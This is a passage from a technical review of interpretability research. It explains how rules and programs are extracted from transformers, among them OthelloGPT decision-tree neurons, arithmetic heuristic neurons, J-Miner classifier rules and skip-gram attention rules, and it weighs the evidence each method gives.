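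The program for keeping a running total modulo 3 is a clearer example. Its formula divides by the old total plus the new number minus 2.53. This divisor changes sign as the sum of the two goes from 2 to 3, which makes the answer drop from 2 back to 0. The program correctly returns 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1 for sums of 0 to 4, but few readers would guess from the formula that it computes remainders.

### Results against MIPS

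The Discrete Transformer's extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks. Zhang, Bi and colleagues list MIPS as perfect on the same 20 and on binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program reached 99%. Both methods fell short on balanced brackets, binary division by 3 and motion in a magnetic field, where the Discrete Transformer scored 98%, 67% and 2%. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, such as a moving average. These totals are weak evidence about performance on the full MIPS benchmark, because Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out tasks like recognising palindromes, whose rules PySR's usual operators can't express.

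The transformer programs are also less general than some of the MIPS ones. For running totals, the model reads ten inputs and then writes ten outputs. After it writes a total, the next input to add is nine positions back, so the extracted rule is "add the number nine positions back to the current number". With twenty inputs, the correct offset would be nineteen. MIPS produces a loop that reads one input at a time, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs in this way.

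Limiting MLPs to two inputs makes their formulas easier to find but can make training harder. A small two-layer model with this limit failed to learn the parity of the last three bits, but succeeded when each MLP could read three numbers. Two layers should be enough to combine the first two bits and then add the third, so training probably caused the failure, not the architecture. Larger models learn the tested tasks reliably but tend to duplicate components. On the task of adding the last two numbers, a small penalty on the output weights shortened an oversized model's program from 78 lines to 22.

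### Choosing among equivalent programs

Changing the architecture can change which algorithm appears. When the task is to output the larger of the last two numbers, a Discrete Transformer normally copies the preceding number and uses an MLP to compute

$$\max(x_t,x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1}+\max(0,\,x_t-x_{t-1})$$

Zhang, Bi and colleagues then removed the MLPs. The retrained model solved the task with a windowed-extremum head, which finds the larger number and copies it.

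They produced a similar change by hiding information from the model. In a simulation of a spring, the model usually learns $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$, where $y_t$ is the position and $x_t$ an input. When they hid the two most recent positions, it learned $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$. Substituting $y_{t-2}-y_{t-3}+x_{t-1}$ for $y_{t-1}$ in the first rule gives the second, because the two $y_{t-2}$ terms cancel.

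This control is useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form. But each change produced a different algorithm for the same task, so a program from a constrained transformer is not good evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn from the same data. An ordinary transformer can also use operations that these architectures remove. For example, the bracket program from the previous section averages over all earlier tokens, which a head that copies one number can't do in a single step. To extract a program for running averages, Zhang, Bi and colleagues had to put ordinary soft attention back.

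### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then removed every component that a given task didn't need and read what was left, rather than converting it into code.

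One circuit can be read as an if-then rule for closing strings: if an opening quote appears earlier, write a closing quote of the same type. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key to find the quote, and the second's as its value to copy the quote's type. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that connect them) and 9 weights.

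A circuit for closing lists is less exact. The model must write `]` after a flat list and `]]` after a nested one. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another applies a threshold to the average. Since two open brackets among twenty tokens give the same average as one among ten, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model write `]` instead of `]]`. It did, even in the full model, and long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error.

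In a third task, the model has to track whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and retrieve the type.

Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same overall prediction error. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to interpret. Replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activation preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit destroyed that performance. But they acknowledge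 that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. This difference is another reason that findings about a sparse model may not apply to a dense one.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quote after a double-quoted string. A similar edit to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense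 model contains directions that influence the same decisions, but it may compute and use them through a different circuit.

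## Logical rules fitted to recorded activations

Researchers who have only an ordinary trained model can still record its activations on thousands of inputs and fit a rule to the recordings. The rule's conditions are yes-or-no facts about the input or the model's internal state, and it predicts either one neuron's activation or the model's final decision. When the target is a neuron, this resembles the older decompositional methods, except that the rule comes from data instead of a search through the neuron's incoming weights. A rule fitted to data may use a fact that merely correlates with the real cause, so a good fit needs support from interventions.

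### The board-game model

Much of this work uses a model of the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn.

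OthelloGPT is a decoder-only transformer with eight layers. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). It receives only the list of moves so far, never the board or the rules, and predicts the next move. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. OthelloGPT is a good test case because it learned its weights through ordinary training, unlike Tracr's compiled models, and researchers know exactly which rules it should follow.

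A rule about the board is a plausible description only if the model represents the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount how researchers established that OthelloGPT does. Li and others first trained linear probes to read each square as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda and others then labelled squares "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards, and editing activations along the probes' directions changed the model's predicted moves.

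Singh and colleagues also checked whether the model contains a second copy of the board. They trained a probe at the end of layer 5, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. That layer therefore has one linear representation of the board, and a rule can reasonably use "D1 is theirs" as a variable.

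In 2024, Lin and others found single neurons in OthelloGPT that behave like if-then rules. One neuron in layer 1 carries out this rule:

```
if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied
    then mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs
```

The rule is often right, but not always. If the player chose A4 to trap discs in another direction, the discs on B4, C4 and D4 keep their colours, and other parts of the network must correct the mistake. Lin and others also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect the board patterns that make a particular move legal. They described the model as a "bag of heuristics", meaning that it uses many local rules instead of one procedure for the whole board.

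### Decision trees for single neurons

Lin and others had identified the layer-1 rule by studying an individual neuron. Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to every MLP neuron. The trees could use 320 yes-or-no facts about a position: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the last square played, and whether the last move flipped its disc. Each tree checks at most four of these facts before it predicts the neuron's activation. The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games, because training on up to 30,000 games brought only small further gains.

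Here is an invented tree of this kind, for a neuron that responds when a move to C0 is legal along one diagonal (C0, D1, E2, F3):

```
C0 empty?
  no:  0.0
  yes: D1 theirs?
    no:  0.1
    yes: E2 theirs?
      yes: F3 mine?
        yes: 2.1
        no:  0.2
      no: E2 empty?
        yes: 0.1
        no:  2.4
```

To turn a tree into a logical formula, Singh and colleagues first divide its final values into "on" and "off", choosing the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. In the example, 2.1 and 2.4 are on. The path to each "on" value becomes a list of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the lists. The path to 2.4 includes "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty", which simplify to "E2 is mine". The result is:

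```
   (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine)
OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine)
```

Logicians call an OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form. The first line of this formula covers a move that traps one disc, and the second a move that traps two. Trapping three discs takes five conditions, one more than a tree of depth 4 can test, so these trees can't fully describe a neuron that detects longer lines of discs. With a formula for every neuron, a researcher can also enter a board pattern and list the neurons whose formulas it satisfies.

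Singh and colleagues scored each tree with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum(a-\hat a)^2}{\sum(a-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a$ is the recorded activation, $\hat a$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the neuron's average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In layer 5, 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%) scored above 0.7. These rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the model works out which moves are legal. A score of 0.7 still leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, so some of the 913 formulas are rough descriptions.

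The trees fitted better than two simpler alternatives, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the facts, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A weighted sum fits conditions joined by AND poorly. For example, if a neuron outputs 3 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, giving each condition a weight of 1 correctly predicts 3 when all three hold but wrongly predicts 2 when only two do. RIPPER, an older algorithm that builds lists of AND rules, predicted only whether a neuron was on or off, and did worse than trees trained for that task. RIPPER's rules have the same logical form as the trees' rules, so the gap presumably comes from how the two methods search for conditions.

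A tree could fit a neuron's activations well by using squares that only correlate with the ones that matter. To check this, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the directions of the board probes to find the squares the neuron is most sensitive to. The trees' most important squares matched that set better than the squares chosen by lasso or RIPPER did.

A tree describes only the condition of a rule, so what a neuron does when that condition holds has to be determined from its output weights. When the researchers looked for neurons that detect a flip at G2, two of the four best matches wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream, and the other two had different functions related to G2.

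### Replacing and removing the rule neurons

Singh and colleagues replaced all the neurons that scored above 0.7 with the outputs of the trees fitted to them. They did this in progressively more layers, excluding the last, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted the same neurons or held them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The activity of these neurons therefore matters, and the trees capture most of what the rest of the network uses from it. The test provides little evidence about the other neurons, which kept working normally throughout.

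In a more specific test, the researchers checked whether each neuron matters for the pattern in its formula. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control, then zeroed every neuron whose formula matched the target pattern. If the formulas are right, this should lower the square's probability in positions where only the target pattern makes the move legal, and leave it unchanged where only the control pattern does.

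Accuracy is a poor measure of this effect. If eight moves are legal, each should get a probability of about 1/8, but an answer counts as correct as long as all eight rank above every illegal move. In one example, the score for a legal move fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which cuts its probability relative to an unaffected move by a factor of about 90, but the answer still counted as correct because the illegal moves scored about 2.2. Singh and colleagues therefore also measured how often the square's probability fell below 10%, 5% or 1% of its original value.

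| How often the square's probability fell below | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

On the strictest measure, the effect outside the central 4×4 area was ten times as large for the target pattern as for the control (0.077 against 0.0076). The researchers excluded the 12 central squares after seeing weaker results there, so the fourfold difference across all 60 squares is the safer figure. Either way, the neurons selectively affect the patterns in their formulas.

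But 0.077 is small in absolute terms. In more than 92% of the outer-square positions, the move kept over 1% of its probability after every matching neuron was removed, and in about two thirds it kept over 10%. Something else in the model must also detect the pattern, possibly neurons that the trees describe badly, groups of neurons that work together, or attention heads, which the method doesn't cover. The formulas are therefore better evidence of what particular neurons contribute than of how OthelloGPT as a whole identifies legal moves.

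Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes on its activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also identify whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal for the other player. The probes don't show which neurons fail. Local detectors may work less well on a crowded board because lines of discs tend to be longer there, but this is untested.

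### Arithmetic as many narrow rules

Large language models seem to do arithmetic with similar neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four pretrained models on prompts such as `226 - 68 =`. Its main model, Llama3-8B, represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the addition models in earlier sections received separate digits.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were necessary for good performance. Many of them respond to a recognisable numerical pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a result leaves a certain remainder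 when divided, when a number fits a digit pattern, or when the two operands are equal. Neurons that respond to only one operand often feed later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers.

Several such neurons together can identify an answer that none of them could identify alone. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers from 140 to 165, and a third promotes numbers that end in 8. The first two ranges overlap from 150 to 165, and the only number in that overlap that ends in 8 is 158, the correct answer.

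Nikankin and colleagues drew up their list of rule types by looking at the neurons, rather than letting a tree choose the conditions as Singh and colleagues did. For each neuron, the Nikankin team compared the prompts on which it was most active with the prompts that a rule type should cover. An overlap of at least 0.6 counted as a match, and a neuron could match several types. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one rule type. The threshold is lenient, since a neuron can match a rule even when many of the prompts that activate it most fall outside that rule.

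The interventions give firmer support. When the researchers set all the neurons of one rule type to zero, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The average drop on other prompts was smaller. The researchers attribute the remaining accuracy partly to neurons that miss some of the prompts they should respond to, and partly to other rules that support the same answer. In a second test, removing neurons from several rule types that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, at the end of training and at earlier checkpoints.

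The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues found that the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, which contradicted their initial suspicion that too few rules covered the failed prompts. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, but this is close to restating that the model failed, because these neurons supply most of the answer's score. It also doesn't predict which wrong number the model will write.

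### Separate rules or one algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that these neurons implement an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. A model could then add by rotating, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 100 provides the tens digit.

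To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the model's actual vector for a number with the nearest point on a fitted helix. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector. They also modeled the inputs to the most important neurons as combinations of waves with these periods. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

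The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the neurons together implement an algorithm. They disagree less about single neurons than their titles suggest, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is periodic with period 10, and one that responds to a range of results could be responding to one peak of a longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that would settle the question, where the model turns the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum. They accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use, and found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

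*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found more organisation in Llama-3.1-8B than the word "bag" implies. When asked a question like "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Moving the relevant activations from `6+8=` into a question about months often made the model answer February, and moving activations from the August question into an addition prompt made it produce 14. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often found the right sum.

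Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons fall into groups, each computing the sum on a circle with a different period. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Each neuron can still have a simple condition, such as responding to even sums, but a list of 28 conditions would not show that the neurons form one reusable adder.

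Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama models, where some neurons were important across symbols, Python code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, when the model solved a problem in code or words but failed on it in symbols, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run repaired over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentage suggests, because the copied neurons write the answer, which the successful run had already computed.

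The labels also varied with the format. Naganna and colleagues applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification separately to each format. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same labels in all three formats. The labels otherwise overlapped considerably, but a label fitted to recordings from one kind of prompt may not describe the neuron on another.

### J-Miner and the decisions of a classifier

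Rules for individual neurons don't show how the model combines them. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a single short rule to a model's final decision. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B separately for each of six tasks with two possible labels, such as detecting spam or toxic comments. They then looked for internal variables that predict which label the model chooses.

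J-Miner names each variable after a vocabulary item. It converts the residual stream into a score for every vocabulary item, at each token of the message and in each of the last ten layers. The conversion uses an average estimate of how a change at that layer affects the final layer. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring items at each token and layer, and excludes words from the instructions and labels, such as "toxic". A variable such as `bad` is on if `bad` appears anywhere among the remaining items.

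A variable can be on even when its word isn't in the message. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, "soooo" turns on the variable `amazing`. Similarly, "NOT bad" in a rule means only that `bad` didn't reach the top three anywhere.

To choose variables, J-Miner discards any that are on in fewer than 3% of the examples used for fitting. It ranks the others by

$$\Delta(v)=\left|P(v\text{ on}\mid\text{model chooses }1)-P(v\text{ on}\mid\text{model chooses }0)\right|$$

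Suppose `cash` is on in 70% of the messages that the model classifies as spam and 10% of the others, a gap $\Delta$ of 0.6. A rule that uses only this variable matches the model on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, for an average of 80%. In general, the best average for a one-variable rule is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta$. Finding the smallest set of variables that reaches a given fidelity is NP-hard, so J-Miner takes the top-ranked variables. This can select near-duplicates like `bad` and `worse`, but it lowers fidelity only slightly for short rules. With two variables, average fidelity was 81.1%, against 82.1% for pairs chosen by exhaustive search.

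J-Miner combines the variables into either a Boolean formula or a scorecard. The formula joins at most five conditions with AND and OR. The scorecard starts from a fixed score, adds a positive or negative weight for each variable that is on, and predicts label 1 if the total is above zero. J-Miner fits both to the model's decisions, not to the correct labels.

The table shows how a small scorecard applies to the "twilight" message. All the weights are invented, but `amazing`, `bad` and `worse` were also on for this message in the real rule.

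| Variable | Invented weight | On? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | +0.3 |
| `amazing` | +1.6 | yes | +1.6 |
| `happy` | +1.2 | no | 0 |
| `bad` | −1.9 | yes | −1.9 |
| `worse` | −1.5 | yes | −1.5 |
| Total | | | −1.5 |

The total is below zero, so the scorecard predicts "negative", as the real scorecard did. If `bad` were off, the total would be +0.4 and the prediction would change. By contrast, the Boolean formula J-Miner found for this task predicted "positive" only if both `bad` and `worse` were off, so `amazing` could not outweigh either of them.

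### How well the short rules match

Averaged over the six tasks, the rules agreed with the model on 76.7% of test inputs with one variable and 88.8% with 16. For comparison, the researchers used the same selection and fitting procedure to build scorecards from 16 words that appear in the messages. The table shows fidelity for each task.

| Task | Always the commoner label | 16 words | Boolean, up to 5 conditions | 16 internal variables |
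|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

The word scorecards averaged 71.7%, so the internal variables carry more information than the words they are named after. A variable's name appeared in the message only 9.8% of the times the variable was on. Scorecards that ignored those cases scored 88.6%, almost as well as the full ones. Results also varied widely between tasks. A single variable gave 95.0% for spam but 58.3% for sarcasm, barely better than always choosing the more common label.

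These results show that the rules are accurate but less transparent than they look. A reader can follow the addition in a scorecard, but the hard part of the task, turning on `amazing` in response to "soooo", happens inside the network. The rule takes the result of that step as given, much as an abstract state machine can represent a whole model as one basic function.

The variables' names also depend partly on the choice of method. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives to J-Miner's usual method. Average fidelity was 90.8% with a simpler conversion to vocabulary items and 91.7% with a sparse autoencoder, both slightly above the usual method's 89.9%. They preferred the usual method because 63 of its 64 variables were complete English words, compared with 24 of 64 for the simpler conversion. Since quite different variables predict the decisions about equally well,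 we can't tell from fidelity which ones the model relies on.

Another experiment shows even more clearly that high fidelity doesn't guarantee internal accuracy. The researchers trained a small text model to predict the 16 variables directly from the message, then applied the same scorecards to its predictions. The model got an average of 3.7 variables wrong per message, yet fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Further training to imitate the classifier's decisions raised fidelity to 93.3% but made the predicted variables less accurate overall. Most mistakes pushed the score towards the label the classifier had chosen.

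Gao and colleagues also tested the rules by deleting words. For each message, they found the variable with the largest contribution to the score and deleted the words where it was on. If the variable had raised the score, the deletion should lower the model's own preference, and vice versa. In one toxic comment, `hate` was on at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words changed the model's decision to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the decision unchanged.

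Across the tasks, the model's preference moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time, compared with 48% when the researchers deleted the same number of random words. The difference ranged from 6.7 points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity. The rules help locate words that affect the model's preference, but deleting a word can change several variables at once, so the test doesn't show that the chosen variable caused the effect.

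### Inputs that the classifier gets wrong

A rule can match a model's correct decisions just by being good at the task, so the model's errors are a harder test of the rule than ordinary inputs. When there are only two labels, the rule matches the model on an error only if it makes the same mistake.

The six classifiers made 281 errors on the 3,300 test inputs. The 16-variable scorecards reproduced 186 of them (66.2%), and the word scorecards 143 (50.9%). Judging by the reported figures, J-Miner's scorecards agreed with the models on about 90% of the inputs that the models got right. Overall fidelity therefore overstates how well the rules describe the models' mistakes, because errors make up less than a tenth of the test.

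Gao and colleagues included a control that makes the 66.2% harder to interpret. They kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the model's decisions. These scorecards reproduced 179 errors (63.7%), only seven fewer, and their overall fidelity was 88.7%. Fitting the weights to the model's decisions therefore added very little, so most of the ability to reproduce errors must come from the variables, which can already contain the model's misreading of the input. For example, if "soooo" wrongly turns on `amazing`, even weights fitted to the correct labels may lead to the wrong answer. Some of the 281 inputs may also have doubtful labels, since people disagree about what counts as toxic or sarcastic. On those inputs, a rule could match the model without sharing a mistake.

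## Rules and programs for attention in pretrained language models

The decision trees fitted to OthelloGPT describe neurons but not attention heads. A rule for a head has to describe both where the head attends and what it then adds to the residual stream. Where the head attends is harder to describe, because a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others.

### Skip-trigrams

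In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out early rules for attention heads, using language models with a single attention layer and no MLPs. In such a model, the current token can influence the prediction directly, as "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. All other influence passes through a head, which attends from the current token to an earlier one and changes the scores of possible next tokens. They call the resulting three-token pattern, `[source] … [destination][out]`, a skip-trigram. One example is `Israel … K` → `nes`, where `K` and `nes` begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

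Researchers can read skip-trigrams from the weights without running the model. Multiplying a head's query and key matrices by the token embeddings gives a table of how strongly each destination token attends to each source token. The D-RASP decompiler later used the same product. A second table, from the value and output matrices, gives the effect of each source token on the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that every entry has a meaning, but nobody could keep them all in mind. Many entries describe copying, in which a head raises the score of the token it attends to. By a measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of 12 heads mainly did this.

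Splitting a rule between two tables also causes errors. Suppose a head makes "mind" likely after `keep … in` and "bay" likely after `keep … at`. Its first table must let both `in` and `at` attend to `keep`, and its second must let `keep` make both `mind` and `bay` more likely, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their tables.

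A list of skip-trigrams is incomplete even for a one-layer model, because the softmax makes source tokens compete for attention. A token can therefore cancel a skip-trigram by drawing attention away from the source, even if it has no effect of its own on the scores. The paper mentions this only in a footnote.

### Attention as a sum over pairs of features

In a deeper model, a head reads vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so tokens are no longer the natural units for rules. Friedman and colleagues' 2025 work on attention features kept the form of the skip-trigram but replaced its tokens with sparse-autoencoder features. One autoencoder splits the vectors entering a head into input features, with directions $d_j$ and activations $f_j(x)$. Another splits the head's output into output features, each with a direction $u$ used to measure its activation.

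Before the softmax, the score that position $t$ gives to position $i$ becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\,f_k(x_i)\,A(q,k),\qquad A(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_k$$

The paper calls $A(q,k)$ the attention score of the pair. It is high if a position with feature $q$ tends to attend to a position with feature $k$. The activation of an output feature is

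$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\sum_k f_k(x_i)\,S(k)\Big),\qquad S(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

where the weights $a_{t,i}$ are the softmax of the scores $\alpha_{t,i}$. The value score $S(k)$ measures how much feature $k$ raises the output feature when the head attends to it. Both $A$ and $S$ depend only on the weights and the autoencoders' directions, so researchers can compute them before running the model on any text. The formulas ignore whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

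### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A pair gives a skip-gram rule if its attention score is high and its key feature has a positive value score. The paper's example is `[Canada/US] … [speak/talk]` → English, which applies to "In Canada, most people speak".

If the key feature attracts attention but has a negative value score, the query-key pair gives an absence rule, such as `[Montreal] … [speak/talk]` ↛ English. For the prompt "In Montreal, Canada, most people speak", this rule stops the head from promoting "English". Friedman and colleagues call a feature like `Montreal` a distractor.

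A counting rule arises when a text contains both patterns that make an output more likely and patterns that make it less likely, and the outcome depends on how often each kind occurs. In "People in Toronto, Vancouver, and Montreal speak", "Toronto" and "Vancouver" make "English" more likely, and "Montreal" makes it less likely. These sentences only illustrate the rules, and the paper does not report finding these rules in a model.

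We can illustrate the competition with invented numbers. Suppose `speak` gives a score of 2 to `Canada`, `Toronto` and `Vancouver`, 4 to `Montreal`, and 0 to the rest of the sentence, which we treat as one token. The value scores are 1 for `Canada`, `Toronto` and `Vancouver`, −0.2 for `Montreal`, and 0 for the rest. Every active input feature has an activation of 1.

| Places in the sentence | Attention to places that favour "English" | Attention to `Montreal` | Sum | Output feature |
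|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.881 | | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Montreal, Canada | 0.117 | 0.867 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Toronto, Vancouver, Montreal | 0.210 | 0.776 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

In the second row, `Montreal` switches the feature off mainly by drawing attention away from `Canada`. Even with a value score of zero, it would have cut the sum from 0.881 to 0.117. Its slightly negative value score then takes the sum below zero.

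In the third row, a second favourable place switches the feature back on. The feature is active whenever the sum of $e^{\text{score}}\times\text{value}$ is positive, because dividing by the softmax total can't change the sum's sign. Each favourable place contributes $e^2\times 1\approx 7.4$, and each `Montreal` subtracts $e^4\times 0.2\approx 10.9$. Two favourable places therefore outweigh one `Montreal`, but four don't outweigh three occurrences of `Montreal`. The paper's counting rule simply compares the two counts, which would be exact only if both kinds of place had equal influence.

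A real example of an absence rule comes from the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. One output feature is active at `com` when `://` occurs earlier, as in most web addresses, but not if the address contains `twitter`. The attention score from `com` is 0.079 for `://` and 0.097 for `twitter`. Their value scores are 0.119 and −0.007, so `twitter` suppresses the feature almost entirely by drawing attention away from `://`. Someone looking only at the texts that activate this feature would probably describe it as "the end of a web address" and miss the exception.

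### Testing skip-gram rules on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 output features for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For the input features, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible query-key pairs. To narrow these down for each output feature, they considered only the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores.

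Two methods rank the resulting 10,000 pairs. The first multiplies each pair's attention score by its value score. The second uses a small set of texts to estimate how much the output feature would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly. The top pairs become a list of skip-grams joined by OR, which predicts that the output feature is active if any of the skip-grams is present.

Some lists are very short. One first-layer feature is active mostly because of a single pattern, `If … then`. Another responds to texts about cars, and describing it takes many patterns, which pair words like `vehicle` and `truck` with words like `sober`, `cruise` and `seat`.

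For the main test, the researchers sampled 100 output features per head. They tested each feature's list on equal numbers of texts where the feature was most active and random texts where it was inactive. Precision is the share of predicted activations that occurred, recall is the share of actual activations that the list predicted, and F1 combines the two.

The paper plots results for lists of up to about a thousand pairs. Longer lists had higher recall. Ranking by estimated effect reached high recall with fewer pairs than ranking by weights, but had lower precision. F1 was generally lower in later layers, which also needed longer lists. The researchers conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most features well.

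That conclusion depends on a lenient test. Half the texts are positive, so a rule that always predicted "active" would have an F1 of 0.67. The negative texts are also random, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that few of them contain the right pattern together with a distractor. A list that ignores `twitter` would therefore lose little F1, even though it gets every address containing `twitter` wrong. The researchers also count precision as 1 when a list makes no positive predictions, which can inflate the scores of short lists.

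The rules are also less readable in later layers because, while an input feature in the first layer corresponds to particular tokens, one in a later layer is the result of earlier computation. Expanding a later-layer feature into earlier rules gives longer patterns like `[a] … [b] … [c]` → `d`, but leaves out whatever the MLPs do. The output features have no formal description, so a person still has to work out what each one means.

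### How common absence rules are

To look for absence rules, the researchers took the strongest query-key pair for each output feature. They then checked whether any other key feature had a higher attention score with the same query and a negative value score. The paper summarises the results in several ways that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter | Features in the first layer that have a distractor |
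| Over a third | Skip-gram features with at least one distractor, apparently also in the first layer |
| A majority | Skip-gram features with a distractor, apparently across all layers |
| 5% to 25% | Texts containing a skip-gram pattern that also contain its distractor |

The first three figures are compatible because distractors become more common in later layers, as a chart in the appendix shows. The last figure counts texts instead of features, and a feature may have a distractor that rarely appears alongside its pattern.

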